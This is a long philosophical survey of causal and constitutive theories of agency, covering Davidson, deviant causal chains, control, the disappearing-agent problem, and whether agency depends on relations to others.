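# Causal and Constitutive Accounts of Agency, and Whether Agency Depends on Relations and Context

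## What do causal and constitutive accounts of agency disagree about?

Agency is the capacity to act, and the exercise of that capacity. People exercise it when they cross a road, write a letter or keep a promise, but not when they fall asleep or bleed from the nose, which are things that happen to them. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain this difference, and two disputes recur in the modern literature. The first is about what agency consists of. Causal accounts explain it by the mental states that cause a person's behaviour. Constitutive accounts, in the sense used here, hold that norms of self-governance or responsibility are part of what agency is. The second dispute is about whether agency belongs to the individual alone or depends partly on her relationships, her circumstances and how other people treat her.

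In ordinary life, we often need to tell actions apart from things that merely happen. Ferrero (2022), in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Agency*, remarks that it would be a mistake to dodge a dog that is chasing you as if it were a flying ball. The dog has a goal and will change course to reach it. A person chasing you also has a goal, but you can ask her what she thinks she is doing and expect an answer. Constitutive theorists think that being open to this question is part of what makes her the kind of agent she is. A causal theorist can agree that she is open to it but treat this as secondary. On this view, she acts because of how her mind moves her body, and people question her because she acts.

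### Raising an arm

Your arm might go up because someone tickles you in your sleep, or because you raise it to hail a taxi. A camera might record the same movement both times, but only the second is something you do. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if you subtract the fact that your arm goes up from the fact that you raise your arm.

The usual answer is a mental cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts that for Descartes, Hobbes and Hume, this cause was a desire, a volition or an act of will. Philosophers who give this answer today tend to name an intention instead. But subtracting the arm's rising from the raising of an arm assumes that the action divides into the rising and some further component, so that a philosopher could explain the action by listing simpler things, none of which is itself an action. Some philosophers think that no such list will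 ever add up to an action. Many of them are followers of Elizabeth Anscombe, whose book *Intention* (1957) did much to found the modern subject.

People also do several things at once. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection whose opening paper dates from 1963, Davidson (2001) imagines that he flips a switch at home, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that someone is home. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, even though he turned on the light on purpose and alerted the prowler unintentionally.

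So whether an action is intentional depends on how it is described, and so does whether a given reason explains it. Wanting the light on was Davidson's reason for flipping the switch but not for alerting the burglar, even though the two were the same event. Alerting the burglar was still something he did, because the event was intentional under another description. If he had instead tripped in the dark and fallen against the switch, the light would still have come on and alerted the burglar, but there would have been no action, because nothing he did would have been intentional under any description.

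Davidson counts flipping the switch and alerting the burglar as one action, but Alvin Goldman held that they are two, because they involve two different properties, and that the first generates the second. Anscombe thought this was like counting Dickens as two men because he wrote both *David Copperfield* and *Bleak House*. But if there is only one action, as she believed, it seems to happen before itself, since you flip the switch before you alert the burglar. The dispute between causal and constitutive accounts does not depend on who is right about the counting. Both camps can say that alerting the burglar is something you do, and that it counts as your doing only because of something you did intentionally.

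### A conception and a theory

That last thought is part of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard conception of action, which Anscombe and Davidson shared. This conception explains action in general in terms of intentional action. It also closely links acting intentionally with acting for a reason. Anscombe and the early Davidson thought these were the same thing, but many philosophers of action now claim only that people typically have reasons for what they do intentionally.

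According to the standard causal theory, an event is an intentional action, done for a reason, if and only if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make the action reasonable from the agent's own point of view, such as wanting the light on and believing that the switch controls it. Many later versions give the central role to intention, which settles what the person will do in a way that a desire alone does not. The phrase "in the right way" excludes deviant causal chains, in which the right mental states cause the right movement but in a way that keeps it from being an intentional action. By extension, a being has the capacity to act intentionally if its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause fitting movements in the right way.

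One can accept the standard conception and reject the causal theory. Anscombe explained intentional action by the agent's special knowledge of what she is doing. Scott Sehon and other defenders of teleological explanation explain an action by the goal it was directed at, and deny that citing a goal is citing a cause. If either account is right, the causal theory is false, but the standard conception can still be true.

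Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe object to the conception, arguing that an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intention. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that philosophers who begin with human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of more elementary agency. A defender can answer that the conception covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. That seems a fair answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim to have said what agency is in general.

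### Two uses of "constitutive"

The word "constitutive" has two uses in these debates, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

In one use, "constitutive" describes a norm. A constitutive norm applies to you because of what you are doing, whether or not you also agreed to it. The rules of chess, for example, partly define chess, so they apply to anyone who plays. A player who moves her rook diagonally has made an illegal move, but a toddler who pushes the rook across the same squares has broken no rule, because he isn't playing. Many philosophers think that truth is a constitutive norm of belief, so that a false belief fails by a standard internal to believing. Constitutivists hold that agency has norms or aims of its own in the same sense, and that these explain why some reasons bind every agent.

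The other use of "constitutive" describes a way one thing can depend on another. A pianist depends causally on the teacher who trained her, but the teacher is not part of her playing, and she can still play after the teacher has died. A duet depends constitutively on its second player, because there is no duet without him. In the case of agency, the causal claim is that other people help to produce an agent, while the constitutive claim is that her relations to them are part of her being an agent.

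A norm can be constitutive without constitutively depending on other people. Someone who plays both sides of a chess game alone is still bound by the rules. So arguing that agency has constitutive norms does not show that agency requires more than one person.

The causal theory also states what intentional action consists in. On this theory, a movement's causal history is part of what makes it an intentional action. The movement counts as one only if certain mental states caused it, just as a mark in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it. The label "constitutive" therefore doesn't distinguish the two camps by itself. They disagree about whether intentional action consists only in mental states and their causal role, or also in norms and responsibility.

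Causal theorists also use norms. Davidson thought that explaining an action by the agent's reasons always justifies it in a "somewhat anaemic" sense, because the agent saw something in favour of what she did. He also thought that a normative idea of rationality was central to working out what a person believes and wants. But on his account these norms help to settle which mental states she has, and those states then cause her actions. Constitutive theorists think the norm binds the agent herself, so that she falls short as an agent when she violates it.

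A theory of agency can be both causal and constitutivist. In his early work, David Velleman proposed that a desire for self-knowledge is among the causes of every intentional action, which makes his theory causal. Because that desire is always present, all action also aims at self-knowledge, which makes the theory constitutivist too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action concludes more generally that a causal theory is compatible with a constitutive aim, as long as the right mental state is always among the causes.

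Responsibility, the other proposed ingredient, comes in two forms. A person is answerable for what she did if others may demand her reasons for it, and accountable if she is open to sanctions, blame or other responses for it.

Someone might be answerable without being seriously accountable. A friend can ask why you took the long way home, and you owe her a reply, but nobody will punish you for the detour. Answerability, the weaker notion, is therefore the more plausible ingredient of agency as such. Ferrero includes both among the marks of what he calls full-blooded agency, the developed human kind, and says the dog has neither.

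The dog is a problem for any simple statement of the constitutive view. It chases you with a goal, and many people would say that it does so intentionally, but there is no point in asking it for a justification. A constitutive theorist can deny that the dog acts intentionally, which sounds strained, or she can limit her claim to full-blooded agency. If she limits it, the causal theorist may reply that they never disagreed, because his theory covers all intentional action and hers covers one sophisticated kind. Some of the dispute is probably verbal in this way, but a real disagreement remains about whether a complete account of the human pursuer's mental states, and of how they moved her legs, would leave out part of what it is for her to act.

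Ferrero's survey of the field suggests why philosophers favor one account or the other. An account in terms of psychological causes promises to show how agency fits into the natural order, and it can in principle cover agents that are not alive. It is weaker at explaining the normative side of human action, that is, why reasons should have authority over a person as well as the power to move her. Philosophers who begin with responsiveness to reasons build that authority in from the start, but they have more trouble accounting for simple creatures and showing how a capacity they describe in normative terms fits into a world of causes. On the causal side, Davidson concedes in the introduction to his essays that his request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered".

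### Two questions that vary independently

Accounts of agency can differ on whether norms are among its ingredients, and on whether facts about the individual alone settle that she is an agent. Answering one question leaves the other open, so there are four possible combinations of answers.

| | Individualist: facts about the individual alone settle it | Relational: relations to others are part of it |
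|---|---|---|
| **Causal ingredients** | The standard causal theory: the agent's own desires, beliefs and intentions cause her movements in the right way | A causal theory on which having beliefs and desires at all requires a language shared with others |
| **Normative ingredients** | Korsgaard: an agent makes herself one by governing her conduct by principles | Recognition accounts: being an agent consists partly in others' treating one as the author of one's actions, whom they can ask for reasons |

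Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian moral philosopher, represents here the view that self-governance is part of agency. Recognition accounts often draw on Hegel. The table omits some thinkers, including Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who thought that action in the fullest sense depends on others to whom a person can make herself known. Her account is relational, but the others in it serve more as an audience than as people who demand reasons.

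Davidson comes close to combining causal ingredients with relational scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, he held that only creatures with a language have the attitudes that cause intentional action. If nobody can have a language without other speakers, then having those attitudes requires relations to others. This doesn't settle whether the dependence is constitutive. If other speakers are needed only to teach the language, an individualist can accept everything said so far. The account becomes relational only if a person's thoughts would lose their content without other speakers.

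Normative accounts of agency also give some support to relational ones. If answerability is part of agency, it is natural to suppose that there must be someone to answer to, and Ferrero describes a social element as a constitutive aspect of the practices of justification and accountability. But this conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because a person can ask herself why she acted when nobody else is there to ask. An individualist who replies this way has to explain why a person would be bound to answer her own question, given that she could apparently let herself off whenever she liked.

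## Is an action intentional because of what caused it?

Around 1960, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that a person's reasons could not be causes of what she does. *Reasons, actions, and the will* illustrates their view with Gilbert, who knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude. On this view, his decision explains his kneeling but did not cause it. Davidson's article "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) did most to overturn this consensus, and many philosophers now take the opposite view for granted.

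### Having a reason and acting for it

Davidson starts with the claim that having a reason for an action means having two attitudes. One is a pro attitude toward actions of a certain kind, such as a desire, a moral view, a social convention or a passing urge. The other is a belief that this action is of that kind. He calls the pair the agent's primary reason. A pro attitude need not include a judgement that the action is worth doing. Davidson imagines a man with a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, who does not think it worth doing even when he gives in.

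People often have more reasons than they act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus the barber will give him one. He might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that he can get it there. Both pairs of attitudes make the trip reasonable, but suppose Larry went only for the haircut. How well each pair justifies the trip doesn't determine that the haircut was his reason for going.

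Davidson's argument can be set out in steps:

1. A person can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without performing it for that reason.
2. So "she did it because she had this reason" means more than "she had this reason, and she did it".
3. Showing that the reason justifies the action doesn't supply the missing element, because a reason she didn't act on might justify the action equally well.
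4. Causation would supply it, and causation is a relation we already rely on to explain other events.
5. No satisfactory alternative is available.
6. So the primary reason for an action is its cause.

An example later in the article illustrates the first step. You might poison Charles when you want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Davidson points out that you could be wrong about which motive moved you. So there must be a fact about which one did, and your having both motives does not settle it.

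The fifth step is the easiest to attack. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, says that Davidson's main argument for treating reasons as causes is that there is no real alternative. His opponents' alternative was that a reason explains an action by redescribing it and so placing it in a familiar pattern. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm to signal a turn, and we understand the movement once we see it as signalling, against a background of roads and rules. Davidson replies that the whole background could be in place and the explanation still be false. The driver may be approaching his turn and know that he ought to signal and how to do it, but raise his arm to wave to a friend.

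A more recent alternative uses counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose that Mary eats asparagus, which is healthy and delicious. Löhrer and Sehon say that health was her reason if she would have eaten it even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy. They think these counterfactuals are true because of the purposive structure of her action, not because of causal relations between her mental states and her movements.

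The proposal has trouble with backup reasons. Mary might have eaten the asparagus for its health benefits, but liked the taste so much that she would have eaten it anyway. Then the counterfactual about health is false, even though health was her reason. Perhaps a more careful set of counterfactuals would avoid this, but a causal theorist will still want to know what makes them true. The answer "its purposive structure" comes close to repeating that she ate it for her health. Davidson's argument still seems stronger, though there are more alternatives to his view than there were in 1963.

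### Can a reason be a cause?

In much of his article, Davidson answers arguments that reasons are the wrong sort of thing to be causes. The best known, the logical connection argument, starts from David Hume's view that a cause and its effect are distinct, so neither logically guarantees the other. But a driver signals intentionally only if he wants or intends to signal. Melden concluded that the wanting and the signalling are too closely connected logically to be cause and effect.

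Davidson answers that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between events. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true as a matter of logic, but A still caused B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if exposure to the sun caused it, but the exposure and the burn are still distinct. The encyclopedia also notes that Annette Baier had found similar problems in Melden's argument in 1962.

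Even after this reply, explaining an action by a desire might seem trivial, like saying that a tablet dissolved because it was soluble. Davidson thinks that even the explanation by solubility is informative, since not everything dissolves in water. Explaining an action by a desire is more informative, because people also show their desires in other ways, including in their feelings and in actions that the desire gives them no reason to do. We can therefore identify a desire without relying only on the action it is supposed to explain.

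Another objection is that attitudes are states and causes are events. Davidson replies that we often name states as causes, as when we say that a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect. There is usually a suitable event as well, such as the driver noticing that his turn is coming up.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré objected to treating reasons as causes because causal claims imply general laws. If a spark caused a fire, similar sparks in similar conditions should cause fires. But if a man hands over his wallet because someone threatens him, he might not do the same next time. Davidson agrees that no strict laws link reasons to actions, but he denies that a causal claim requires a law stated in the same terms as the claim. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would look for a law connecting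 events on page 5 with events on page 13. Davidson holds that some law must cover the two events under some description, which for reasons and actions might be neurological.

These replies have persuaded most philosophers that reasons can be causes, but they do not show that being caused by reasons is enough to make a movement an intentional action.

### The formula, and the turn to intentions

With Davidson's primary reasons as the right mental states, and following the way Speaks arranges the conditions, the causal theory becomes:

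> S intentionally does A if and only if, for some feature F,
> (i) S has a pro attitude toward actions with F,
> (ii) S believes that doing A has F, and
> (iii) this attitude and this belief cause S to do A in the right way.

In 1963 Davidson claimed that an action is intentional only if these attitudes cause it, not that every movement they cause is intentional. In a footnote he expressed the hope of finding sufficient conditions. Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", he had given up that hope.

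By then, other philosophers had tried to state when attitudes lead to action. Paul Churchland proposed a law that a person will do something if she wants some end, believes that doing it is the best way to achieve that end, has no overriding want, knows how to do it and is able to. Davidson replied that she might still fail to put the want and the belief together, just as people fail to draw conclusions that follow from what they believe. The term "overriding" is also suspicious if the only sign that a want overrides the others is that the person acts on it.

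Davidson also changed his mind about intention. He originally held that when James goes to church "with the intention of pleasing his mother", the phrase describes what James does more fully and does not refer to any state of his. But people also intend to do things they never start. A man may intend to build a squirrel house and never pick up a hammer, so there may be no action for the phrase to describe. Davidson came to think that intending was the basic notion.

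Michael Bratman gave further reasons for treating intentions as states distinct from desires and beliefs. I may want clean teeth and believe that going to the dentist is the way to get them, yet stay at home for a year until I intend to go. Someone who finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive for her holiday also has to pick one before she can book a hotel, and she can pick one without judging it better.

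Once intention has the central role, the desire and the belief cause the intention, and the intention causes the movement. The formula becomes:

> S intentionally does A if and only if an intention of S's to do A causes S to do A in the right way.

This gives a better picture of how people get from wanting to doing, but the last four words are still there.

### The nephew and the climber

Roderick Chisholm described a nephew who intends to kill his uncle and inherit the uncle's fortune. While driving to his uncle's house, the nephew accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. His intention causes him to drive, and his driving causes the death he intended, but he does not kill his uncle intentionally.

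In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do this. This want and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would make letting go reasonable from his point of view, and they cause his hand to open, but he never chose to let go.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency distinguishes the two cases using the notion of a basic action, which is roughly something a person can do without doing anything else in order to do it. Moving a hand is usually a basic action, while killing someone never is. The nephew performs many basic actions in steering the car, and the deviance comes later, between those movements and the death. The climber performs no action at all, because the deviance comes between his attitudes and the movement of his hand.

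The shift to intentions handles Davidson's original climber, who never forms an intention to let go. But suppose the climber does decide to let go, and this intention unnerves him so much that his hand opens. His intention to open his hand causes it to open, but he still doesn't open it intentionally. Davidson saw that adding another attitude to the causal chain would not help. If we require the climber's want and belief to make him want to loosen his hold, we can still ask how they produced this second want and how it made him let go.

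Philosophers have had more success explaining why the nephew did not kill his uncle intentionally. David Armstrong suggested that the outcome must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned it would. Mele and Moser later required it to follow the agent's plan, and the nephew's plan did not include running down a pedestrian.

Anyone who requires events to follow the agent's plan must say how closely. If a gunman's bullet glances off a lamp post and kills his victim, most people would say that he killed her intentionally, even though his plan didn't include the lamp post. Davidson discusses Daniel Bennett's example of a gunman who misses widely but stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample his victim. This seems too far from the plan for the killing to be intentional. But if the plan was only "fire the gun, and so bring about his death", events followed it exactly. A defender of this requirement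 has to say that plans normally include assumptions about how things work, such as that bullets kill by hitting people. That is plausible, though it leaves borderline cases. It also doesn't help with the climber, because his hand opens just as he intended.

One response to the climber is to leave "in the right way" unexplained. Alvin Goldman thought that science should find out which causal routes count. Speaks compares the causal theory of perception, on which seeing a tree requires the tree to cause your experience in the right way. Philosophers can accept this theory without knowing how the optic nerve works. But Speaks also asks whether this response leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents' "because". It leaves part of Davidson's unexplained. He can still say that reasons must be causes, which his opponents deny, but he can't use his theory to say what makes the climber's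 movement different from an action. A formula with "if and only if" in it was attractive because it was supposed to explain that difference.

### Three repairs

Alfred Mele suggests that forming the intention must be the proximate cause of what the agent does. In the revised story, the climber's intention makes him nervous and the nervousness opens his hand, so the intention is not the proximate cause. Magill, in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, places the immediate cause in the climber's awareness, which would also rule the case out as intentional action.

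But something always comes between an intention and a movement, because nerves must carry signals from the brain and muscles must contract. A defender can answer that the action starts in the brain, so the intention only has to be the proximate cause of the first signals. This excludes the nervous climber, but not a climber whose intention directly triggers a spasm through some fault in the brain, with no fright in between.

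Harry Frankfurt proposed a different repair. He thought that an agent guides her action while it is going on, so it is a mistake to look only at what happens before the movement. Kieran Setiya develops this into the requirement that the agent's desire continue to guide her behaviour towards its object. The climber doesn't meet this requirement, because his attitudes start the movement and then play no further part, and neither does a man whose intention sets off a single spasm.

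This seems closer to what goes wrong on the rope, but it needs some care with quick actions, since flicking a switch is over almost before anyone could correct it. Frankfurt allows for guidance without intervention. A driver who coasts downhill and is satisfied with his speed still controls the car, because he would brake or steer if he needed to.

Guidance must be more than continued causation. The climber's intention could keep him terrified, and the terror could keep his fingers trembling until the rope slips free, after which he calms down. His intention would then sustain the process until it reached its goal, but he wouldn't be guiding anything. Anyone who uses guidance to explain the right way of causing a movement therefore has to explain guidance without describing it as controlling the movement "in the right way".

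Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith offer a more informative condition, which requires the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends and to her information about how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to the climber by imagining changes in his situation. If the rope had been stickier, a man who was letting go intentionally would have opened his hand differently. If he had noticed a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips, he would have changed what he was doing. The frightened climber would have done neither. The same test excludes the man with the spasm, and also the trembling climber if his trembling would not have adjusted to such changes.

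Sensitivity handles the cases that defeat the other two repairs, but Peacocke noticed a problem with it. A neurophysiologist might read a patient's intentions from his brain and choose each time to stimulate the patient's nerves so that his body moves as he intends. The patient's movements would be sensitive to his intentions in every detail, yet many philosophers doubt that he would be the one making them. Bishop therefore rules out causal chains that run through another agent's decisions. This gives the right answer but seems ad hoc, since an electronic implant that did the same job would presumably let the patient act.

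### Can separate parts add up to an action?

Some critics think that attempts to repair the causal theory are bound to fail. Horst (2015) argues in *Actions and accidents* that when someone acts intentionally, it is no accident that she is doing what she intends to do, and that the causal theory is, for systematic reasons, ill-equipped to account for this.

For a causal theorist, an intention and the movement it causes are separate things, and each could exist without the other. The movement also happens to match what the agent intended. To rule out luck, the theorist adds another link, such as guidance or sensitivity. But this link is also a relation between separate things, so someone can describe a case in which it too holds by accident. The neurophysiologist is arguably such a case.

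Horst proposes that an intention is a special kind of cause, one that essentially represents its effect. This partly restores the logical connection between intention and action that was once used to argue that intentions are not causes. Davidson would have accepted that we describe intentions by what they are intentions to do, but Horst's claim is about the nature of the cause itself, not only how we describe it.

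The frightened climber is a challenge for this view too. His intention represents his hand opening and causes it to open. To exclude this case, Horst has to say that an intention must produce its effect as the thing it represents, and it is hard to explain this without again saying "in the right way". If Horst answers that the notion is basic, he avoids the problem by giving up on a full explanation. That may be the correct response, but a causal theorist could also call non-deviant causation basic.

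The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Douglas Lavin among the critics of "decompositional" accounts, which build action out of simpler components. His "Must There Be Basic Action?" (2013) questions whether there are any basic actions, things a person does without doing them by doing something else. Causal theorists need basic actions. On their view, a person may signal by raising her arm, but the chain must end in something she does directly, and there her attitudes cause a plain bodily movement. But raising an arm takes time, and she raises it the first few inches in order to raise it all the way. If the movement itself contains means and ends, it is not a plain event that her attitudes merely set off.

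The causal theorist can reply that people rarely think about the first few inches of a movement. Someone who means to raise her arm leaves the details to her motor system, and this seems to be how bodies ordinarily work. The reply is strongest for quick, practised movements and weaker for something like threading a needle, where the person attends to each small movement of her fingers.

### Control

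Recent causalists have looked to how people control their bodies. Wayne Wu argues that cases of deviance involve a lack of attention. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie trace these cases to failures in motor intentions, which specify a movement in fine detail. On their view, the climber's general intention to let go does not direct his fingers through a suitable motor intention.

In *The Shape of Agency*, Shepherd (2021) gives a more general account. He starts from the idea that an agent's intentions, and perhaps some of her other mental states, contain plans. Following Myles Brand, he represents a plan as a triple ⟨A, h, g⟩, where A is a set of types of behaviour, h arranges them by how they depend on one another, and g specifies which results are the goals. Two people who follow the same recipe share A and h, but they differ in g if one wants a cake and the other only wants to test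 the recipe. An agent's behaviour can match her plan more or less closely.

An outcome can match an agent's intention perfectly without being under the agent's control. Shepherd describes Frankie, a hopeless batter who has never hit a home run. Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and does both. It is natural to say that Frankie had no control over the home run because his intention didn't cause it in the right way, or "non-deviantly". But Shepherd points out that this account of control would be circular if causing something non-deviantly just means causing it under the agent's control.

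He tries to break the circle by asking first what it is to *have* control. He keeps Frankie's intention fixed and varies the circumstances, so that the ball arrives one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles are slightly more tired. He then asks how often Frankie would hit a home run across all these variations. Frankie's success rate would be very low, and a great hitter's would be much higher. For the answer to be useful, we must specify what stays fixed and what varies, and the set of circumstances must be large enough that adding more would make no real difference to the result. An agent has control over carrying out a plan to the extent that her behaviour would repeatedly match the plan across such a set.

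Unlike Frankie, the climber has excellent control over his hand, but he isn't exercising it. For Shepherd, roughly, causation is non-deviant when an agent who has control behaves in normal ways in carrying out a plan. This account becomes circular again if "normal" means "in the way that intentional actions normally come about". To help avoid this, we can again vary the circumstances and ask whether the route from intention through terror to open fingers would keep matching the climber's behaviour to his plans. If he had planned to let go only after shouting a warning, or with his left hand first, terror would not have produced the planned behaviour.

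A critic in Horst's position could answer that a reliable connection might still succeed by accident on a particular occasion. So suppose that whenever the climber intended to let go in a certain way, his terror produced exactly that movement, and adjusted it if the rope was sticky or he changed his mind. It would then be much less clear that anything deviant was going on. We might conclude that this is how his nervous system carries out his intentions, and that the unpleasant feeling is incidental.

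This seems to be the best reply that causal theorists have, but if they accept it, they can no longer look only at the chain of events that led to a movement. Two climbers could have the same intention, the same terror and the same hand movement, but differ in what they would have done if the rope had been stickier. On Shepherd's approach, one of them might have let go intentionally while the other did not. Whether a movement's causes make it intentional would then also depend on what the agent could have done in circumstances that never arose. Shepherd describes his view as "not exactly reductionist".

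## Does a causal account leave the agent out?

Some philosophers think a causal theory would leave out the person who acts, even if causal theorists could say exactly when someone's attitudes cause her movements in the right way. This is the problem of the disappearing agent. If a desire, a belief and an intention cause a climber's hand to open, the climber can seem to be only the place where this happens.

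Himmelreich, in *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem*, states the problem as an argument with two premises. Suppose you reach for a cup and it ends up in your hand. The argument then runs:

1. You caused the cup to be in your hand.
2. If you caused this, your mental states did not.
3. So a theory on which your mental states caused it is false.

A causal theorist can accept the first premise and reject the second, as Alvin Goldman did in 1970. When a stone breaks a window, both the stone and its hitting the glass cause the damage, and we normally see no need to choose between them. Similarly, a person might cause something because her attitudes cause it. But a person, unlike a stone, can object to what goes on inside her. If she wishes that an attitude had no power over her, it is less obvious that she causes whatever the attitude causes.

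### Two people at odds with what moves them

Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes a drug addict who hates his addiction. He craves the drug, but he also wants to abstain, and he wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. He takes the drug anyway. His craving and his belief that the drug will satisfy it cause his action and make it reasonable in Davidson's thin sense. Yet he might truthfully say that the force that moved him was not his own.

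In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), David Velleman describes a man who meets an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. His friend's offhand comments provoke him, and he raises his voice and answers more and more sharply until they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over several weeks into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his replies so sharp. He might say that his resentment was speaking, not he. Nothing unusual happened in his nerves or muscles, and his attitudes affected his behaviour as attitudes normally do. But Velleman doubts that the man himself made the decision or carried it out.

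One could reply that the man made each remark intentionally but did not intentionally end the friendship, since he did not know he was ending it. A causal theorist who says this has to explain why the outcome was not intentional, even though the man had decided on it and his decision led to it. The addict is a simpler case, because he knows what he is doing and plainly does it on purpose.

### Which attitudes speak for a person?

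Frankfurt's own explanation of the addict uses second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. The addict, however, wants his desire to abstain to be the one that moves him. Frankfurt calls this kind of second-order desire a second-order volition. A person identifies with a desire when she wants it to move her. Another addict might be delighted with his craving and identify with it, and a third might not care which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt calls someone who never cares about this a wanton, and denies that he is a person.

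Gary Watson objected in 1975 that second-order desires are only more desires. Suppose a man wants not to be moved by his wish to rest, but thinks his father drilled this disapproval of rest into him. He could disown it just as the addict disowns his craving. If we add a third-order desire in favour of the second-order one, he could disown that too. Watson thought that a person's values were a better guide to where she stands. Velleman replied that she can be alienated from her values as well.

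Velleman concluded that a person can step back from any attitude she can examine. He therefore looked for a motive that drives the examination itself, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Suppose you want to shout at a colleague, but you also want to keep the peace and think you have better reason to keep it. Your desire to act in accordance with reasons adds its force to your wish for peace, which may then prevail even if the urge to shout was stronger at first. If you asked whether you should have the desire to act in accordance with reasons, you would be looking for a reason, and so would already be acting on that desire.

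Velleman holds that reasons are considerations that make an action intelligible to the person who performs it. This links his proposal to the desire for self-knowledge, which he treats as a motive in all action. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, he explains that an agent wants to know what she is doing while she does it, and that she gets this knowledge mainly by knowing what she is about to do. Once she expects to keep quiet, for example, she comes to know what she is doing by keeping quiet.

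Velleman needs a desire that is essential to agency and that explains what goes wrong with the unwilling addict, and it is unclear whether one desire can do both. A desire to act for some reason or other may be impossible to lose while remaining an agent, but the addict satisfies it, since his craving gives him a reason. A desire to act for the best reason explains what went wrong with the addict, but someone in despair might stop caring about the best reason and still act.

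Michael Bratman thinks self-governance doesn't require an attitude that a person cannot disown. In papers from 2000 and 2001, he appeals to self-governing policies, which are general intentions about how to treat one's desires when deliberating. A woman with a bad temper might still want revenge but have a policy of never treating that desire as a reason when she decides what to do.

Watson's question applies here too. Why should this policy represent where she stands any more than her wish for revenge does? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman gives two answers. First, the policy helps to establish and support her identity over time. She adopts it in spring, remembers it in autumn, and makes plans that rely on it. On a view that goes back to John Locke, psychological connections like these are part of what makes her the same person throughout. Second, the policy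 specifies which desires she will treat as justifying reasons, so it shapes the point of view from which she assesses her other motives. Its authority comes from these roles, which it can have even though she may revise it later.

Still, a woman might keep to a policy of thrift that she adopted when she was poor, yet feel that it belongs to the person she used to be. Bratman also requires that a person be satisfied with her policy, meaning roughly that it does not conflict with her other self-governing policies. If her discomfort is only a feeling, and no other policy conflicts with thrift, his account implies that the policy still represents her standpoint. That may be right, since people sometimes feel estranged from commitments that are still theirs, but it is hard to be sure.

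Frankfurt, Velleman and Bratman hold views between the causal and constitutive accounts. They share the constitutive theorists' interest in self-governance, but they explain it by the causal roles of a person's attitudes. Korsgaard holds that a principle can unify a person as an agent because it binds her, whereas Bratman holds that a policy unifies her because of how it works in her psychology over time.

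### Acting badly and not acting at all

Alfred Mele thinks it is a mistake to look for an attitude that plays the role of the agent. Agents deliberate, decide and act, and desires do none of these things, so a desire could be the agent only metaphorically. Velleman can answer that he meant only that the desire does the agent's work, as a mechanical pump can do the work of a heart, and not that it is literally a person.

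Mele also argues, without relying on the metaphor, that Velleman confuses taking part in an action defectively with not taking part. The unwilling addict finds the dealer, counts out the money and fills the syringe. He does these things against his better judgement, but he is still the one who does them, just as a person who drives badly is still driving. On Mele's view, a human agent is a human being who acts. The causal theory was meant to explain what it is to act intentionally, and it needn't also explain what it is to act wholeheartedly or with self-control.

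Hornsby's paper *Agency and Alienation* quotes a note in which Velleman concedes that an agent participates in every action "in the sense that he does it". His complaint was that the standard theory fails to capture human action "par excellence".

The addict has a suitable belief and desire that cause his movement in the right way, yet he doesn't govern himself, so full self-governance takes more than that. But the example doesn't show that an alienated person fails to act. It depends on the addict's acting, because if someone had injected him in his sleep, he would have no conduct of his own to feel alienated from.

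Ally (2025), in *Action, Reason and Will*, argues that the distinction Mele relies on, between intentional and self-governed action, is not a principled one. If so, it seems that the unwilling addict either governs himself when he takes the drug or doesn't take it intentionally, and both are hard to believe.

Hornsby points out that Velleman's contrast also leaves out most of what people do on an ordinary day. For example, a woman puts on her coat, leaves the office, buys an evening paper and catches the bus home. She expresses no deep values and hardly deliberates, but her actions aren't defective, and we don't need an extra attitude to explain how she came to be involved in them.

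### The agent as a cause

Hu (2024), in *The Disappearing Agent and the Phenomenology of Agency*, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of the problem. On the weak reading, the causal theory needs a richer psychology, such as Bratman's policies. On the strong reading, no theory that allows only events and mental states as causes can capture the agent's part, however rich its psychology is. If the strong reading is right, the causal theory leaves out the woman on her way home as much as it leaves out the addict.

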